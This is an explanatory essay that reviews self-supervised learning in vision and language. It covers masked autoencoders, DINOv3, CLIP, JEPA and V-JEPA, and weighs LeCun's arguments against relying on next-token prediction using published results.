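LeCun's group has since moved towards putting the safeguard against collapse directly in the loss. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) describes one such method, VICReg. It adds a penalty if any number in the embedding varies too little across the batch, and another if two of the numbers are correlated. A constant embedding doesn't vary at all, so it incurs the first penalty in full. VICReg is easier to understand than BYOL but still needs tuning. On a small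 dataset with ten categories, it scored 90.1% with the best weights for the two penalties and 10.0%, no better than guessing, with the worst.

### Masked autoencoders

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021), also from Facebook, went back to BERT's recipe. A standard image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches, and training hides 147 of them at random. An encoder processes only the 49 visible patches. A small decoder then takes their embeddings, along with markers for the missing patches, and predicts every missing pixel. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. After pretraining, developers keep only the encoder.

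Masked autoencoders hide 75% of an image's patches, a far larger share than BERT hides of a text. Kaiming He and colleagues explain that images are much more repetitive than text, so a model can often fill in one missing patch by extending the lines and textures around it, but this no longer works when most of the image is hidden.

The best masked autoencoder reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, a record for methods that used only ImageNet's data. A large vision transformer scored 85.9% with this pretraining and 82.6% without it. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the same network to detect objects, it reached an average precision of 53.3 after pretraining on pixels and 49.3 after pretraining on labels.

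The linear-probe results were less impressive, as the table shows. A dash means that the sources here give no figure.

| Method | Network | Linear probe | Fine-tuning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 69.3% | – | Chen and colleagues |
| BYOL | ResNet-50 | 74.3% | 77.7% | Grill and colleagues |
| DINO | Base vision transformer | 78.2% | 82.8% | Caron and colleagues |
| Masked autoencoder | Large vision transformer | 73.5% | 84.9% | He and colleagues |

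The masked autoencoder has the biggest gap between the two tests, even though its network is larger than DINO's. (Its 84.9% comes from a shorter training run than the 85.9% above.)

### Is predicting pixels a mistake?

One of LeCun's two reasons for avoiding pixel prediction was that uncertainty leads to blurred predictions. Masked autoencoders do make blurred predictions, but they still learn useful embeddings. The blur matters little because the predicted images are discarded.

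He and colleagues also had the model predict visual tokens instead of pixels, so that it could represent its uncertainty with a softmax, as language models do. If failing to represent uncertainty were the problem, this should have helped. After fine-tuning, the token version scored 85.3%, while a version that predicted pixels rescaled within each patch scored 85.4%. In a linear probe, the pixel version led by 73.9% to 71.6%. In another experiment, arranging the visible patches in a regular grid made the task easier and the reconstructions sharper, but the linear-probe score fell from 73.5% to 66.0%.

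LeCun's other reason, that pixels contain too much irrelevant detail, holds up better. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) split small photographs into components, ordered by how much of the variation in pixels each explained. A classifier trained on the top components, which explained 90% of the variation, reached 45% accuracy, while one trained on the bottom components, which explained only 20%, reached 55%. Most of the variation in pixels comes from large areas of colour and brightness, but telling a cat from a dog often depends on fine detail.

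A model that minimises pixel error learns the top components first because they reduce the error most. It learns the useful ones late, which would explain why masked autoencoders keep improving even after 1,600 passes through ImageNet. Balestriero and LeCun also trained two networks, one of them with extra guidance from labels. The two reconstructed images equally well but differed greatly in how accurately they recognised ten categories, so a low reconstruction error guarantees very little about how useful the embeddings are for recognition.

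The same paper explains why masked autoencoders work as well as they do. Using a linear model, it shows mathematically that hiding patches with a well-chosen mask can shift learning towards the useful components, while adding random noise to the pixels cannot. The conflict between reconstructing a photograph and learning what matters in it also nearly disappears when images have no background.

JEPA is meant to avoid the problem by predicting embeddings. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* compared its image version, I-JEPA, with a masked autoencoder of the same architecture. In a linear probe, I-JEPA scored 79.3% after 300 passes through the data, while the masked autoencoder scored 77.2% after 1,600. The gap was much larger on iNaturalist, a test of identifying species, where I-JEPA scored 47.6% and the masked autoencoder 32.9%. But the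 masked autoencoder was better at counting objects, by 90.5% to 86.7%, which suggests that details irrelevant to naming an object may be useful for other tasks.

When the I-JEPA team changed its method to predict pixels instead of embeddings, accuracy with 1% of the labels dropped from 66.9% to 40.7%. That drop probably overstates the disadvantage of predicting pixels. A masked autoencoder of the same size, which also predicts pixels, scored 67.1% with as many labels, although it trained for longer and could use fine-tuning if that worked better. The pixel version of I-JEPA may have scored so low mainly because the recipe was designed for embeddings.

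Kaiming He and colleagues have a good reply to the linear-probe results. When they fine-tuned just the last of the encoder's 24 blocks, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 81.0%. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, did better in the linear probe but worse when at least one block was fine-tuned. The masked autoencoder had evidently learned a great deal about the images in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use.

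LeCun's third claim, that images need a different method from text, therefore holds only in a weak form. Predicting embeddings is more efficient than predicting pixels and gives better results when the network stays frozen, which matters for using one network for many tasks. But his 2024 claim that generative prediction works only for discrete data is too strong, because masked autoencoders are a counterexample, at least for learning embeddings.

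### From ImageNet to billions of images

Even without its labels, ImageNet isn't quite raw data, because people chose its photographs to show particular objects. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (Goyal, Caron and colleagues, 2021) introduced Facebook's SEER, an early attempt to avoid that selection. SEER learned from a billion random Instagram images and scored 84.2% on ImageNet after fine-tuning. This showed that self-supervised pretraining could work on unselected images, but masked autoencoders soon beat SEER's score with about a thousandth as many images.

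Researchers went back to selecting the data for later models. Meta trained DINOv3, released in August 2025, on 1.689 billion images chosen from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of vision models on ultrasound scans. The main model has 7 billion parameters, and Meta used it to train a family of smaller ones.

Training at this scale revealed a new problem. *HERO* (2026), which applies DINOv3's method to tissue images, describes how long training keeps improving the embedding of the whole image but worsens the embeddings of individual patches. The embeddings of patches from the same object stop resembling one another, which harms tasks such as tracing a tumour's edge. DINOv3's remedy, Gram anchoring, computes the similarity between every pair of patches in an image and penalises the student if these similarities drift from those of an earlier copy of the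 network. The embeddings can still change if the similarities between them stay about the same.

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) reports that its model beat specialised systems on a broad range of tasks without fine-tuning, and that its patch embeddings were far better than those of earlier models, including ones trained with captions or similar weak labels. In *CODI* (2026), a different training method beat DINOv3's Gram anchoring by 2.9 points at labelling the regions of an image, though only in a comparison of small models.

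DINOv3 is also good evidence for predicting embeddings. Besides matching whole views, the student learns to predict the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. This is close to JEPA and doesn't require predicting pixels.

### The competition from captions

The strongest rival to self-supervision in vision has been training on captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. Its loss is much like SimCLR's, but CLIP matches a picture with its caption instead of with another view of the same picture. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It scored 76.2% on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's labels. This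 is a third kind of test, so the score can't be compared with those from the other two.

CLIP did for images roughly what GPT-3 did for text, by letting users name a new task in words instead of collecting labelled examples. Self-supervised image models such as DINO are more like BERT in this respect. They learn without text, so someone still has to attach a classifier and train it.

Whether CLIP counts against LeCun depends on how we regard captions. CLIP is a joint-embedding method, and its captions aren't labels in the usual sense, because the people who wrote them weren't trying to train a model. But a caption is still a person's description of what matters in the picture. If vision models needed such descriptions, they would be getting much of their knowledge from language, whereas LeCun argued that a system could get it by looking.

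For several years, image models seemed to need captions, because CLIP, which learns from them, produced embeddings that worked better than self-supervised ones in systems that answer questions about pictures. But the models had also learned from different images. Fan, Tong and colleagues, including LeCun, removed this difference in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) by training CLIP and DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, on the same web images. They then connected each to a language model and tested it on questions about pictures. The self-supervised models gained more from extra data and parameters, were still improving at 7 billion parameters, and caught up with CLIP.

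This is strong evidence that models can learn good visual embeddings without captions. It doesn't show that language is unnecessary for using those embeddings, because the language model had to learn from examples of questions and answers before it could describe anything. Researchers have also combined the two approaches. SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP that Google released in 2025, adds self-distillation and masked prediction to its training on captions, and Meta aligned DINOv3 with text after pretraining.

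Kaiming He and colleagues wrote in 2021 that pretraining in vision was "dominantly supervised". The leading general-purpose models have since largely stopped relying on category labels for pretraining, but self-supervision hasn't taken over vision as it took over text. It works better than training on captions for finding the parts of an image, while captions remain the simplest way to connect images to words. Text never required this choice, because a language model learns to predict the same language that people use to give it tasks.

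## Is predicting text enough? The arguments and the tests

To predict text well, a language model may have to learn about the world that the text describes. If so, much of LeCun's programme for images and video is unnecessary. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a model that predicts the next token well must understand the reality that led someone to write it. In another conversation that year, he gave the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective naming the culprit. The model has to have followed the clues to predict that name, because knowing which words often occur together is little help.

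This is plausible for a nearly perfect predictor. But real models reduce their loss in whatever way is easiest, and a model can predict almost every word of a detective novel without being able to identify the culprit. The argument also applies only to the parts of reality that leave traces in what people write.

LeCun thought text contained too few traces of everyday physics. In his 2022 podcast interview, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023, language models were correctly answering what happens to the object. Evidently they can learn a good deal of everyday physics from texts that mention it only in passing.

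The results of late 2026 are stronger evidence. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve, and many other results relied on it. In November, the evaluator METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models succeed half the time on tasks, largely in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

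But leading models also train on images and by reinforcement learning, which contributes most in mathematics and programming. Their success shows that next-token pretraining is a very good foundation. It doesn't show how far that pretraining would get without images or reinforcement learning.

### LeCun's reply

LeCun accepts the achievements but denies that they bear on the physical world. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling current systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), and he now chairs AMI Labs, which uses JEPA to build world models, which predict the results of actions. The Brown article reports that the company has raised over $1 billion, so LeCun has a large financial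 stake in the argument as well as an intellectual one.

At an event in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that predicting the next word works well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is much less predictable (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). Language, he said, "turns out to be easy". He also contrasted AI that proves theorems with robots that struggle with chores a 10-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*).

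Experts had not foreseen this refutation, so it is odd to call it "predictable." Code and mathematics do consist of discrete symbols, which a softmax handles well, but they are also easy to check, which makes them suitable for reinforcement learning. Language models will stay weak at physical tasks if their success depends on symbols, but if it depends on checking, good simulators could supply the missing rewards and similar methods might work for robots.

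LeCun also said in Seoul that, outside mathematics and software, current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The exception is large, because it means that in those fields, systems pretrained mostly on human writing have gone beyond what people had written.

In his keynote at the computer-vision conference ECCV 2026, published in translation by the Chinese technology site Leiphone, he also conceded that AI systems have a very basic common sense, though nothing like that of people or even animals. He said that people mistake a store of knowledge and skills for intelligence, which he would measure by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of them it can learn. This is a change of emphasis from the 2021 essay, which proposed that background knowledge makes up the bulk of intelligence. The two views are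 compatible if background knowledge makes fast learning possible, but a model could pass many tests of knowledge without meeting the newer standard.

### A child's 10¹⁴ bytes

LeCun's favourite argument against relying on text compares a language model with a four-year-old. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the arithmetic. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available online, and each token takes about three bytes to store. The optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, and a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four:

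Text: 30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Vision: 2 × 10⁶ bytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The figure for vision assumes two million nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte a second. (The Leiphone transcript gives 60,000 waking hours, but four years contain only about 35,000 hours, so this must be a slip.) LeCun estimates that a person would need about 400,000 years to read the text. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

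The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion. If the child and the model receive the same number of bytes, the model's disadvantage must come from the kind of data it receives or how it learns, not the amount of data.

Equal numbers of bytes also don't contain equal amounts of information. A child who looks at the same wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes, nearly all of which repeat the first second. Text is redundant too, but much less so. Counting three bytes per token also overstates the information in text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token conveys at most about two bytes, and less when the context makes it easy to guess.

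Self-supervised learning depends on repetition, because a model can predict a hidden part of a scene only if the visible parts carry information about it. This makes the byte count an even worse measure of how much there is to learn.

A more serious objection to the argument is that people born blind grow up with common sense and normal intelligence without any visual input. This shows that 10¹⁴ bytes of vision aren't necessary, but not that text is enough, because blind people still have touch and hearing and can move things and feel the result.

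A better version of LeCun's argument would drop the byte counts and focus on what text leaves out. People rarely write down how hard to grip a wet glass or how a towel folds when it falls, and they couldn't describe these precisely if they tried. This is a more modest claim than saying text can never lead to human-level intelligence, but it is much easier to defend.

### Next-token prediction as a kind of JEPA

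In October 2026, LeCun and a colleague offered a technical argument that next-token prediction wastes data. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, begin by showing that it has the form of a JEPA. For one prediction, the loss is

ℓ = −h · w_y + log Σ exp(h · w_v), where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

h is the embedding of the text so far, and w_y is the embedding of the correct next token. The first term rewards agreement between them, as in any joint-embedding method. On its own it would lead to collapse, because the model could keep lowering it by giving every text and every token the same vector and making that vector longer. The second term prevents this by penalising high scores for all tokens.

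Suppose there are three tokens, and the correct one scores 2 while the others score 1 and 0. The first term is −2, the second is 2.41 and the loss is 0.41. If the token embeddings collapse so that all three score 2, the first term is still −2, but the second rises to 3.10 and the loss to 1.10.

On this account, the weakness of next-token prediction lies in the views it uses. The text so far and the next token come from the same document, so they share its author's wording as well as its subject. Balestriero and LeCun call these bad views. Two captions that different people wrote for the same photograph are good views because they share only the scene.

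The paper's main theorem concerns models that learn separately from different kinds of data, such as photographs and captions. If the same scenes form pairs in both kinds of data, the two models learn the same embeddings, apart from a rotation. The proof is that this type of loss depends only on which scenes form pairs and how the embeddings are distributed, so both models are solving the same problem.

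However, the theorem assumes that each caption completely identifies its scene, whereas real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows. It also assumes that training finds the best possible solution and that this solution is unique up to rotation. It doesn't cover JEPAs with a learned predictor, the kind LeCun wants to use as world models.

The experiments compared text models with DINOv2, a self-supervised image model, on 1,024 pairs of images and captions. For each pair, Balestriero and LeCun found the image's ten nearest neighbours among the other images and the caption's ten nearest neighbours among the other captions. The score is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common.

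| Text model | Parameters | Alignment with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA with good views | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts as the JEPA | 109 million | 0.111 |
| JEPA with bad views, same texts | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Chance | – | 0.010 |

The small JEPA beat a language model over 600 times its size, but the JEPA with bad views did worse than next-token prediction, so the architecture alone was no advantage. Good views alone weren't enough either. In a smaller experiment, giving a next-token model two captions of each image raised its score only from 0.042 to 0.043, while a JEPA that used the captions as views reached 0.062.

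The efficiency claim needs some qualification. The JEPA reached 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, and next-token prediction reached 0.111 after 900 million, 42 times as many. Each of the JEPA's samples contained three texts, so next-token prediction used 14 times as many tokens. Balestriero and LeCun also didn't score the next-token model earlier in training, so it may have reached 0.111 with fewer samples.

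The good views are a bigger problem, because two of the three texts for each web image came from a captioning model that used CLIP's image encoder. When the researchers used the original web text and a paraphrase of it instead, alignment fell from 0.107 to 0.060. Although the JEPA was never given images, it learned from descriptions generated by a model that was. A fourth training run with a different setting scored only 0.121, although the average of all four, 0.168, was still above Qwen's score.

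Finally, alignment doesn't measure what a model can do. Qwen2.5-72B can answer questions and write programs, while the text JEPA only turns texts into embeddings. Even the winning score means that the text and image models share fewer than two neighbours in ten. The results also give Sutskever some support, because Qwen learned from text alone and its agreement with an image model is about 16 times what chance would give.

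### The uncertainty problem returns

A plain JEPA can fail badly on text. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, hid short spans of text and trained a model to predict their embeddings with a squared-error loss. They then froze the model and compared it with a BERT trained on the same 3 million sentences. The JEPA did no better than guessing on two tests. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, it was 50.0% accurate and BERT 81.9%. On a three-way test of sentence inference, it scored 33.3% and BERT 59.7%.

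Dinh and Vo's explanation resembles LeCun's argument against predicting pixels. If either "lion" or "cheetah" could fill a blank, a model that must output one embedding does best by outputting a point between the embeddings of the two words. If those embeddings are far apart, this point may not represent any sensible word. The model can also reduce its error by moving the two embeddings together, but then it loses the difference between lions and cheetahs. BERT avoids the problem by giving each word its own probability.

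Predicting embeddings therefore doesn't remove uncertainty. It works if the encoder can discard the unpredictable details and keep what matters. An encoder can often do this with the texture of a missing image patch, but in text the unpredictable part is often the meaning. The comparison is small and used only one simple design, and Balestriero and LeCun's model avoids the problem by comparing excerpts from different descriptions of one scene instead of guessing missing words. Still, the comparison suggests that next-token prediction became dominant in text for a good reason.

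*Var-JEPA* goes further and calls the separation between JEPA and generative modelling "largely rhetorical rather than structural". Mathematically, it treats JEPA's predictor as a distribution over the embedding of the hidden part, given the visible part. An ordinary JEPA outputs a single point instead of a distribution and leaves out the decoder that would turn the embedding back into data. Restoring the decoder forces the embedding to keep information about the input, which prevents collapse. The experiments used simulated and tabular data, so they don't show that a decoder would help with video, where irrelevant detail is LeCun's main worry.

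### Learning physics from video

LeCun's case should be strongest for video. In his keynote, he imagined a camera recording the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether someone walks in, and the current frame doesn't show whether anyone will. V-JEPA, the video version of JEPA that he helped develop at Meta, is designed to leave out what it can't predict.

Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested what V-JEPA had learned in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They used a method from research on babies, who look longer at events that seem impossible. The model gets two similar videos. In one, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again, and in the other it vanishes. V-JEPA predicts the embeddings of the coming frames, and its prediction error serves as a measure of surprise. It passes if the error is higher for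 the impossible video.

V-JEPA chose correctly 98% of the time on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes where guessing is right 50% of the time. Multimodal language models and a model that predicted pixels scored closer to chance. This is the best direct evidence for LeCun's third claim, that video needs a different method from text. It is also relevant to the claim about common sense, because nobody had taught V-JEPA that objects continue to exist when hidden.

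The comparison with language models is less fair than the one with pixel prediction. V-JEPA's score came from its prediction errors, while the language models' scores came from their judgments in words, which may not reflect everything the models detected in the videos.

V-JEPA may also have scored well partly because the scenes were simple. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes and colleagues, 2025) used more complex and realistic scenes, and most models scored near 50% while people were almost always right. Those results date from mid-2025, before any of today's leading models, so they are a poor guide to what current systems can do, but they do show that success on the first test didn't carry over easily to harder scenes.

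*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) is evidence for the other side. It tested Veo 3, Google's video generator, by giving it a picture and a written instruction and examining the video it produced. Without being trained for these tasks, Veo 3 could outline objects, simulate the use of tools and draw a path through a maze. It solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor.

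LeCun had said that generative prediction works only for text and other discrete data, which is hard to reconcile with Veo 3's results. But allowing ten attempts is generous, because a robot that drops a glass can't undo the mistake. Veo 3 also learned from videos with captions, and it generates a compressed version of each video that a decoder turns into pixels. Its results therefore don't show that predicting raw pixels is enough, or that a model can do these tasks without language.

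These results don't show which approach is better, because the two kinds of model were tested on different tasks. A fair comparison would train both on the same videos with the same computing power, then use both to control the same robot.

### From prediction to action

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, applied the JEPA approach to robots. Assran and colleagues pretrained it on over a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it how actions change a scene. Given a picture of the goal, the system predicts the results of many possible actions and chooses the actions whose predicted results have embeddings closest to the goal's. It could pick up and place objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, and it needed no rewards.

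This is what LeCun's thesis predicts, since the model got its background knowledge from watching video and needed very little robot data to use it. But it also weakens his comparison with a child. A million hours of video is about 60 times what a four-year-old has seen, and V-JEPA 2 is far less capable than the child. The data aren't equivalent, because internet video is full of cuts and the viewer can't decide where to look or what to touch, but more video alone is clearly not enough.

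Planning is part of what is missing. To pick something up and put it elsewhere, V-JEPA 2 needed people to supply pictures of the intermediate steps. At a conference in Seoul in October 2026, Quentin Garrido, now at AMI Labs, described research that automates this, according to *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026). One world model chooses intermediate goals, such as reaching the object and lifting it, and another works out the movements for each. Success at picking up and moving objects rose from 0% with a single-stage plan to 70% with this method. That is a large improvement on one simple task, but a 30% failure rate is still far too high for useful factory work. Garrido said that over longer tasks, prediction errors accumulate and planning takes more computation.

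He also proposed combining world models with vision-language-action models, which quickly turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In this design, which still uses language, the vision-language-action model would suggest several movements, and the world model would predict their results and select the best.

LeCun himself expects less of language models. In October 2025 he predicted that they would be obsolete within five years (Financial News, 2025). In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he said that within five years researchers might, "at the very best", be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. For both forecasts to be right, world models would have to replace language models while still falling well short of human intelligence.
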